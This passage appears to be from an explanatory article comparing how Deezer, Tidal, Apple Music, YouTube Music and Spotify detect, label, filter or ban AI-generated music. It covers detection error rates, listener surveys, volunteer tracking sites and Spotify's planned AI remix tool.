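In July Deezer went further and said it would delete AI tracks used for fraud, along with AI tracks that nobody had streamed for at least six months. It isn't clear whether the deletions have begun. The October announcement doesn't mention them, and its background notes still list removing content as a possible future step. But the July announcement contained the same notes, so they may be out of date.

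The plan could make a detection error worse. If Deezer wrongly flags a new song by a little-known musician, it stops recommending the song, and if nobody plays it for six months, the song qualifies for deletion. A musician who knows about the rule can prevent this by playing the song once herself. A spammer can do the same, though playing 6,000 tracks on a schedule might look like fraud.

Deezer says its detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. With 90,000 AI tracks and about as many human-made ones arriving each day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human-made ones daily. These are good results if they hold for current music, but nine wrong flags a day would still add up to more than 3,000 a year.

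Deezer labels whole albums instead of single tracks and says this reduces errors. That would be true if it required several tracks on an album to look AI-generated, but the Chicago researchers understood that one is enough. Under that rule, a human-made album of ten songs would be about ten times as likely as a single song to be mislabeled, and one mistake would put a label on all ten.

### Deezer's switch for hiding AI music

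Deezer has also promised a switch that removes AI-generated tracks, albums and "the related artists" from search results. Wendel says it will be available worldwide before the end of 2026, and users will be able to turn it off again. Search is the main way listeners can still come across AI tracks on Deezer, since the service already leaves them out of recommendations.

The switch doesn't seem to have launched yet. Houghton described it in October as already available on Deezer, but *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026) still listed it as planned on 24 November.

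The risk to human musicians depends on what "related artists" means. If Deezer hides only artists whose whole output is AI-generated, the risk is small. If one flagged album is enough, a false positive could remove a musician from search for everyone who uses the switch, even people who type her name. Deezer could avoid this by hiding only the flagged album and leaving her page visible.

### Why Deezer's 42 million and Spotify's 50 million aren't comparable

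Deezer's total is close to the 50 million tracks that Spotify excluded from recommendations, but it covers tracks that Deezer's detector judged to be fully AI-generated, whatever their quality. Spotify counted slop and spam, whether or not it was made with AI.

Deezer's count also covers a longer period, 20 months, while Spotify's probably covers less than ten. Spotify's larger number does not mean that it is stricter or has found more AI music.

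Deezer's data can still give a rough idea of what is in Spotify's total, if the two services receive similar music. At Deezer's spring and summer rate of 75,000 to 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, Spotify would have received 22 to 26 million from January to 20 October. Even if Spotify had excluded all of them, they would make up only about half of the 50 million. The rest would have to be older AI tracks, AI-assisted tracks or spam that people made without AI.

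Press comparisons have obscured this difference. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) repeated the mistake of describing all 75 million tracks that Spotify removed as AI tracks, which would mean Spotify had already deleted more than twice as much AI music as Tidal is about to delete.

### Tidal's move from labels to a ban

Tidal is a much smaller service owned by Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey. On 29 June 2026 it announced that it would stop paying royalties for music it identified as wholly AI-generated and would label such music from 15 July, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. According to the article, the royalty rule applied immediately, but Tidal told 404 Media that the rule began on 15 July.

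Tidal told 404 Media that a track is "wholly" AI-generated only if generative AI made every component. Under Tidal's *AI Policy*, as it stood in August, a track that is 99% AI-generated may go without a label. Tidal limited the rule to avoid false positives, and said it would extend it to "substantially" AI-generated recordings as detection improves. It takes no action against AI-written songs that people perform.

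Tidal also gave listeners a setting to turn off labelled music. The tracks then no longer play, and they disappear from personalised recommendations, usually within a day. This is more thorough than the switch Deezer has described, which affects search.

On 24 November Tidal replaced this policy with a ban on wholly AI-generated music. From 9 December it will delete existing tracks and reject new ones, but AI-assisted music can stay. *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (Landymore, 2026) calls Tidal the only major streaming service with such a ban. Bandcamp, which sells music directly to fans, banned AI music in January.

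MacRumors' *Tidal Bans AI Music, While Apple Music Sticks to Labels* (2026) reports that Tidal's lead, Robert Andersen, expects to delete about 29 million songs and reject 80,000 to 85,000 a day. But Tidal had tagged only about 27 million tracks when it announced the ban, and Boles notes that nobody has explained the gap. Tracks that arrive in the 15 days between the announcement and the ban would add about 1.2 million, which may explain part of it.

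The 27 million tracks were 6.3% of Tidal's catalogue, which implies a total of about 430 million, over four times Spotify's official minimum of 100 million. If Spotify's catalogue were as large as Tidal's, the 50 million tracks it excluded from recommendations would be about 12% of it. Tidal may count duplicates differently, but this is another reason to doubt that Spotify excluded close to half of its music.

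Tidal justifies the ban partly by how little people play the tracks. Andersen said that 96% of AI songs receive no plays. GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) reports more precisely that 96% of the tagged tracks had no streams in the previous three months. People or bots played the other 4%, about 1.1 million tracks. Tidal hasn't published the same figure for human-made music, but it would also be high, since most recent human-made tracks on Spotify have hardly any plays.

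A track that nobody plays and that earns nothing can still clutter search results or appear on the wrong artist's page, as GeekRadar points out, so there can be a reason to delete it. Tidal says it has removed more than 65,000 tracks suspected of impersonating artists by name. Impersonation is a real problem for the artists affected, but those tracks are a small fraction of the 27 million, and Tidal could remove them without banning the rest.

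### What a wrong flag costs on Tidal

Boles reports that Tidal's detector comes from Ircam Amplify, a company linked to the French research institute IRCAM. The company's chief executive says the false positive rate is below 0.02%, an unaudited figure.

If the figure is accurate, Tidal would wrongly reject at most about 22 of the roughly 110,000 other tracks it receives each day. If it checked its whole catalogue, it could also have wrongly tagged up to 80,000 human-made recordings, about one in 340 of the tagged tracks. Until now, a musician whose recording was wrongly tagged has lost some listeners and her royalties on Tidal. From 9 December, the recording will not be available on the service at all.

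Artists can appeal to Tidal through a form that already existed in the summer and that GeekRadar says is still in the current guide. Boles found no appeals process in reports on the ban and argued that Tidal should publish one before the ban takes effect. The problem with the existing form is that the August policy invites an appeal from someone whose track Tidal wrongly tagged and who "did not use AI to create the recording".

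That leaves out a singer who records her own vocals over an AI backing track. The ban doesn't apply to her, because AI didn't make every component. But if Ircam Amplify's detector misclassifies such mixes as fully AI-generated, as Deezer's did, Tidal could delete music its rules allow, and the singer couldn't honestly say she used no AI. Tidal could fix this by changing a sentence on the form and accepting an unaccompanied vocal recording as evidence.

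The rule also weakens the incentive to disclose. Tidal says it will reject tracks whose metadata identifies them as fully AI-generated, so an uploader's only chance of getting such a track accepted is to leave that information out and hope the detector misses it. Tidal therefore can't rely much on metadata, and how well its ban works depends almost entirely on the detector.

### Apple Music's tags from labels and distributors

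Apple introduced "Transparency Tags" in March 2026 to let labels and distributors mark AI use in the artwork, sound recording, composition and music video. The tags were optional at first, and listeners couldn't see them. On 20 August, Alston reports, Apple told its partners that they must use the tags whenever AI created "a material portion" of the content, and that listeners would see "Made With AI" labels later in the year.

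The labels still hadn't appeared in late November, according to Boles. Apple hasn't set a percentage for a "material portion", as RouteNote noted. It says the term includes anything "primarily derived from a generative AI service", according to 9to5Mac, so a Suno song clearly needs a tag. A human-made song with an AI drum part is harder to judge, and two distributors could reasonably disagree about whether to tag it.

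If a song whose singer used AI for the drums gets the same "Made With AI" label as a song someone made by typing a prompt, listeners won't be able to tell them apart by the label. That could give the singer a reason not to mention the AI drums. Alston says the industry is working on separate labels for AI-generated and AI-assisted music, which would help.

The bigger weakness is that Apple relies on labels and distributors to declare AI use honestly. PPC Land (2026) asked what happens when they don't, and Apple doesn't seem to have answered publicly. Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* contrasts Apple with Deezer, which identifies AI tracks itself.

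Apple argues that labels and distributors are in the best position to know how people made their music. This is fair for a record label that was in the studio, but much less convincing for a distributor that has never met its customers. In the Chicago experiment, the 11 distributors identified only 10 of 88 AI songs, so most of them could tag a song correctly only if the uploader told the truth.

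RouteNote reports that Apple has its own technology for identifying AI-generated tracks. Apple knows that these tracks make up more than a third of its monthly uploads, which it could hardly have worked out from optional tags. It could check the tags against the detector's results and ask distributors about any large difference. If a distributor tagged 2% of its deliveries and the detector flagged 40%, Apple would know something was wrong even without being certain about any single song.

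Without such checks, Apple's system will mostly miss AI tracks and seldom mislabel human-made ones. This mainly hurts listeners, who may assume that people made any unlabeled music. Honest musicians also lose out to competitors who hide their use of AI. But nobody loses a song or its royalties because a detector made a mistake.

Tidal's ban may make it harder for Apple Music to get uploaders to disclose AI use. The same distributor often supplies both services and asks the uploader about AI only once, so an honest answer that would only add a label on Apple Music could lead Tidal to reject the track. Tidal is small, so many uploaders may not care, but the effect would grow if larger services adopted the same rule.

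Apple acts against streaming bots used for spam, whether or not the track was tagged. It redistributed the royalties from about 2 billion manipulated streams in 2025, according to RouteNote.

### YouTube Music's labels

Giella writes that YouTube requires uploaders to disclose AI use, and Landymore writes that YouTube Music labels AI tracks. Landymore also counts YouTube among the services that treat AI slop much like other spam and don't oppose AI music in principle. Neither writer describes a rule that keeps labelled tracks out of recommendations or stops them from earning royalties.

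As with Apple, the main risk is that people don't disclose their use of AI. A label also helps only if listeners notice it, and many people who commented on Qajar Jazz's videos apparently hadn't. YouTube could make the label easier to notice by showing it next to the title.

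## Whether listeners should be able to hide all AI music

Spotify decides which tracks are slop or spam and stops recommending them. Critics want it to label every AI track and give listeners a setting that hides them all. Tidal introduced such a setting in the summer, and Deezer has promised one. As of early December 2026, Spotify doesn't seem to have announced one.

Spotify could easily add a switch to hide AI music. *Parents Have Been Waiting Years For This New Spotify Setting* (Greenbaum, 2026) reported in September that Spotify already lets parents filter children's music out of their recommendations. Identifying which of more than 100 million tracks to hide would be harder, and people disagree about how much AI a track must contain to count as AI music.

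### What listeners say they want

Deezer commissioned the research firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Of these, 6,672 used music streaming services. Wendel (2026) published the results in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* on 17 November.

| Opinion | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI music should have a label, whether fully AI-generated or AI-assisted | All respondents | 80% |
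| I want to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music | Streaming users | 72% |
| I would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once, out of curiosity | Streaming users | 61% |
| I would like to filter out fully AI-generated music | Streaming users | 41% |

Far more people want labels than want a filter, and 45% wanted a filter a year earlier. That is still a lot of people, and an optional setting doesn't need majority support because everyone else can leave it off.

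The survey also found that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer contrasts this with its own data on more than 53,000 people who joined the service in October, nearly 57% of whom already had at least one such track in their playlists. The two groups are different, but if they were alike, at least 31% of users would be wrong about their own playlists, because 74% and 57% add up to 131%. A single AI track is enough to put someone in the 57%, so the figure doesn't mean that people listen to much AI music.

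Detection errors probably explain little of the 57%. At the false positive rate Deezer reports, someone with 1,000 human-made songs would have at most about a 10% chance of having any of them wrongly flagged as AI. But one wrongly flagged hit could affect many people's playlists.

Deezer has a commercial interest in these survey results because it sells its detection technology to other companies, and labels are one of the main things that distinguish it from Spotify. That doesn't make the survey wrong, but it is also easy for respondents to agree that services should label AI music, because labels have no downside for them.

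Luminate, which sells entertainment data and doesn't run a streaming service, found more divided opinions in the United States. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026) reports how 1,420 music listeners felt in late 2025 about different uses of AI. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| What AI creates | Comfortable | Indifferent | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A song's instrumentals | 29% | 30% | 42% |
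| A song's lyrics | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| A new song, as composer | 24% | 30% | 46% |
| A new song, as singer | 24% | 27% | 49% |
| A new song in the style or sound of a human artist | 23% | 27% | 50% |

More people were uncomfortable than comfortable with every use, but about half were either comfortable or didn't mind. Interest in AI music has also fallen. In May 2025, the share of people who were less interested in a song because of AI was 13 percentage points higher than the share who were more interested. By September the gap was 20 points, with 44% less interested and 24% more interested, according to Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026). It was also 20 points in November. Most of the fall therefore seems to have happened over the summer, when the Velvet Sundown was in the news, though the surveys can't show whether that was the cause.

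People react more favourably to actual songs than these answers suggest. Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe found that 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music, according to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026). But within a minute of hearing an AI-generated song, people rated it as highly as one labelled human-made, although they were still 15–25% less willing to endorse it. Ratings may also miss music's emotional effect. In research described in MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say*, human-composed music was better at evoking the intended emotions, even when listeners said they preferred the AI music.

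None of this makes a filter pointless. Someone can enjoy a forged painting and still want to know that it's a forgery.

### The case for a full filter

Liz Pelly, a journalist who wrote a book about Spotify, told GBH (2025) that listeners need accurate labels to make informed decisions. She would also label tracks that a service recommends because of a commercial deal, so her complaint is about secrecy in general, not only AI.

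Listeners can't easily identify AI music by ear. In the listening test from Deezer's 2025 survey, people heard two AI songs and one human-made song, and 97% failed. Random guessing should have produced more than 3% correct answers, so many people seem to have been confidently wrong.

Spotify's filter doesn't let listeners hide all AI music, because it targets slop, which Spotify hasn't defined. Holt accused the company of "dancing around" the problem. A listener may object to AI music because companies trained the generators on musicians' recordings without permission. Spotify may still recommend a carefully made Suno song to her, since it isn't slop. A switch to hide fully AI-generated music would let her apply her own standard instead of Spotify's. This is probably the best argument for a switch, because even a perfect slop filter wouldn't meet her objection.

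Some subscribers also doubt that the slop filter works. After Spotify promised in 2025 to deal with slop, people complained on social media that their Discover Weekly playlists were still full of it, according to Futurism's *Eat Your Slop, Piggies*. These complaints are anecdotal and probably predate most of the 50 million exclusions.

The argument about musicians' livelihoods is weaker for now. In the Ipsos survey, 69% of people said fully AI-generated music threatens artists' income. Wendel's October announcement cites a study by CISAC, an international group of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, in which Deezer took part. The study forecasts that nearly 25% of creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028. But Wu and colleagues estimated that AI music received only about 0.3% of Spotify's payouts in early 2026. If every listener filtered out AI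 music and all that money went to human musicians, someone who earns $10,000 a year from Spotify would gain about $30. A filter would matter much more if AI music's share grew towards the forecast.

### The volunteers who track AI music

Some people have built their own tools because Spotify doesn't label all AI music. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* describes two of them, SoullessMusic and SlopTracker.

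SoullessMusic is a database of suspected AI artists on Spotify. Its creator, Graeme Fulton, built a detector from open-source models and data. It also searches a track's metadata for signs of a particular generator and checks whether the artist has a Wikipedia entry. People can submit tracks they suspect, and Fulton reviews each one himself before adding it. On SlopTracker, people upload a file or paste a Spotify link and get an estimate of how likely the track is to be AI-generated.

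Both tools flagged Slime Dot, supposedly a young R&B singer from Las Vegas, who had over 100,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. SoullessMusic based this on three tracks and the unusually fast pace of releases, while SlopTracker estimated a 95% chance that one song came from Suno. In a GQ interview in May 2026, Slime Dot denied being an AI artist, and the magazine presented this as debunking the rumours. GQ later added a note conceding that Slime Dot was an AI avatar.

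404 Media published its article before Spotify's AI Persona badges appeared. Slime Dot seems to fit the definition of an AI Persona, so Spotify may now label cases like this one. It still doesn't label fully AI-generated songs by real people unless they disclose it.

The two sites also estimate how much AI artists earn. SoullessMusic estimates that the artists it tracks earn $5.7 million a year, including $1.5 million for one artist. SlopTracker estimates that AI artists on Spotify's official playlists take $0.1188 a second from human musicians, or about $3.7 million a year. Neither site can see royalty payments, and the estimates depend on how each site identifies AI artists. They are at least plausible compared with the Chicago study's estimate of $13.4 million for five months, which implies about $32 million a year for all AI music on Spotify.

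Fulton admits that false positives will happen. They could do more harm in SoullessMusic's public database than in Spotify's filter, because SoullessMusic names the artists and accuses them of hiding. A musician whom Spotify wrongly excludes loses recommendations, but one wrongly listed by SoullessMusic may also have to convince her fans that she is a real person. Spotify can reduce demand for such lists by labelling more music itself, since it has the original files, the upload history and a way to contact many of the artists.

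### The case against a full filter

"All AI music" has no obvious boundary. A setting that hid any song with AI in it would, like Apple's single "Made With AI" label, fail to separate AI-assisted songs from fully AI-generated ones. Listeners do make that distinction. In the Ipsos survey, 45% said it was acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% said it was unacceptable to make a full track with little human involvement. Deezer's planned switch avoids much of the problem by covering only fully AI-generated music.

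Detection errors would also harm musicians more if the switch hid songs from search, as Deezer's will. If everyone who wants a filter turned it on, a wrongly flagged song could disappear for up to 41% of listeners, but many people never change their settings.

Spotify could reduce these errors by starting with watermarks. According to 404 Media, Suno and Udio both add inaudible watermarks to their songs. If the companies gave Spotify a way to read them, it could hide only watermarked tracks. The filter would miss some AI music, but that may be better than hiding songs by human musicians.

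A filter could also discourage artists from disclosing their use of AI, as Tidal's ban may. If it relied on the voluntary AI Credits, it would hide only songs whose artists disclosed using AI, giving them a clear reason not to. Nobody seems to have tested how much disclosure would fall. Spotify could base the filter only on watermarks and detectors, but listeners who want to avoid every trace of AI would then still hear songs that openly credit it.

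Some AI music also has willing listeners and a person who takes responsibility for it. Schomer lists 14 popular AI acts that together had about 522 million US streams by late February 2026, and names the human creators of nine. The most popular, Xania Monet, was created by Telisha "Nikki" Jones and had about 117 million streams. Others include Nick Hustles, created by Nick Arter, and King Willonius, the comedy act of Willonius Hatcher. According to TechSpot, Spotify's Sam Duboff has accepted that not all AI music is slop.

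This is a good argument against a ban, but a much weaker one against an optional switch. Xania Monet's fans could leave the switch off and keep listening. She would lose only listeners who chose to avoid AI music, though some of them might have liked her songs if they had heard them without knowing AI was involved.

### Spotify's tool for AI covers and remixes

While it filters slop, Spotify is building a tool that lets listeners make AI music. Paying subscribers will be able to turn a folk song into a dance track, for example, or make it sound as if a different artist were singing it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). The tool will reportedly cost $4 to $5 a month on top of a Premium subscription and could appear around the Grammy Awards in February 2027, though neither the price nor the date is final.

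Universal licensed its music for the tool on 21 May 2026. Merlin, which represents independent labels, followed on 4 August and the music publisher Kobalt on 13 August. The distribution company Believe signed on 20 October, the same day that Spotify announced the 50 million exclusions. Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner at the end of October.

Artists have to opt in even if their label has granted a licence. Believe and its distributor TuneCore first ask artists whether they want to hear about AI programmes, and then whether they want to join Spotify's remix tool, according to Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026).

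Too few artists seem to have agreed so far. Spotify's finance chief, Christian Luiga, said in November that the company believes the product is ready but needs more artists before it can launch (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Spotify-CFO deutet Problem bei KI-Remix-Tool an*). One person told the Financial Times that current stars have been harder to persuade than some veteran acts.

Critics say the tool contradicts Spotify's campaign against slop. Kołodziej (2026), in *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*, argues that Spotify fights fake listeners while preparing to sell artificial versions of songs, and that these versions will probably favour songs that are already popular. He also argues that a human cover responds to the many decisions behind a finished song, while a generated one merely varies the product. Sayers (2026), in *Spotify Plans To Charge Extra For A Controversial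 New Feature In 2027*, writes that Spotify will encourage people to pay to flood the service with more AI music. The producer Jermaine Dupri was more open to the idea, provided that artists get paid and can set their own fees.

Spotify replies that the tool rests on "consent, credit, and compensation". It says fan-made remixes are already common and often earn the original artists nothing. Each remix made with the tool will link to the original song, and its royalties will go to the original's artists and rightsholders.

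Consent and payment are a good answer to the charge that Spotify is allowing the abuse it claims to fight. Singers agree to join the remix programme and get paid, whereas spammers clone singers' voices without permission and keep the money. Houghton describes Spotify's approach as "anti-fraud rather than anti-AI", and a licensed remix tool fits that description.

The reply is less convincing about volume and effort. If 1% of Spotify's 293 million subscribers each made ten remixes, they would create about 29 million tracks, most of them probably with little work. Those tracks would resemble slop in the usual sense, even if every artist had consented. Spotify could keep these remixes out of other people's recommendations, but it doesn't seem to have said whether it will.

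Consent also doesn't protect the income of artists who stay out. Luiga said Spotify will pay for streams of remixes from the royalty pool, like any other song. Co-CEO Gustav Söderström told investors that a fan's remix increases the original artist's share of the pool, which means someone else's share must shrink. In the earlier example of a $3,000 pool, Musician A had 600,000 streams and Musician B had 400,000. If fans add 50,000 streams of remixes of A's songs, B's income falls from $1,200 to $1,143, the same drop as when a spammer added 50,000 streams.

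B would lose nothing if people played the remixes instead of A's original songs, or if subscribers' extra fees made the pool 5% larger. Spotify plans to earn additional money from the tool, but Hypebot notes that the Believe announcement doesn't explain how the companies will divide the revenue. Putting enough of the fees into the general pool would answer the objection.

The tool also gives Spotify a commercial reason not to offer a switch that hides all AI music, since the switch would hide something it charges for. There's no evidence that this is why Spotify hasn't offered one. The remixes would be the easiest AI music to hide, because Spotify will know which tracks its tool made. It could let listeners turn them off from the day the tool launches, without using a detector.
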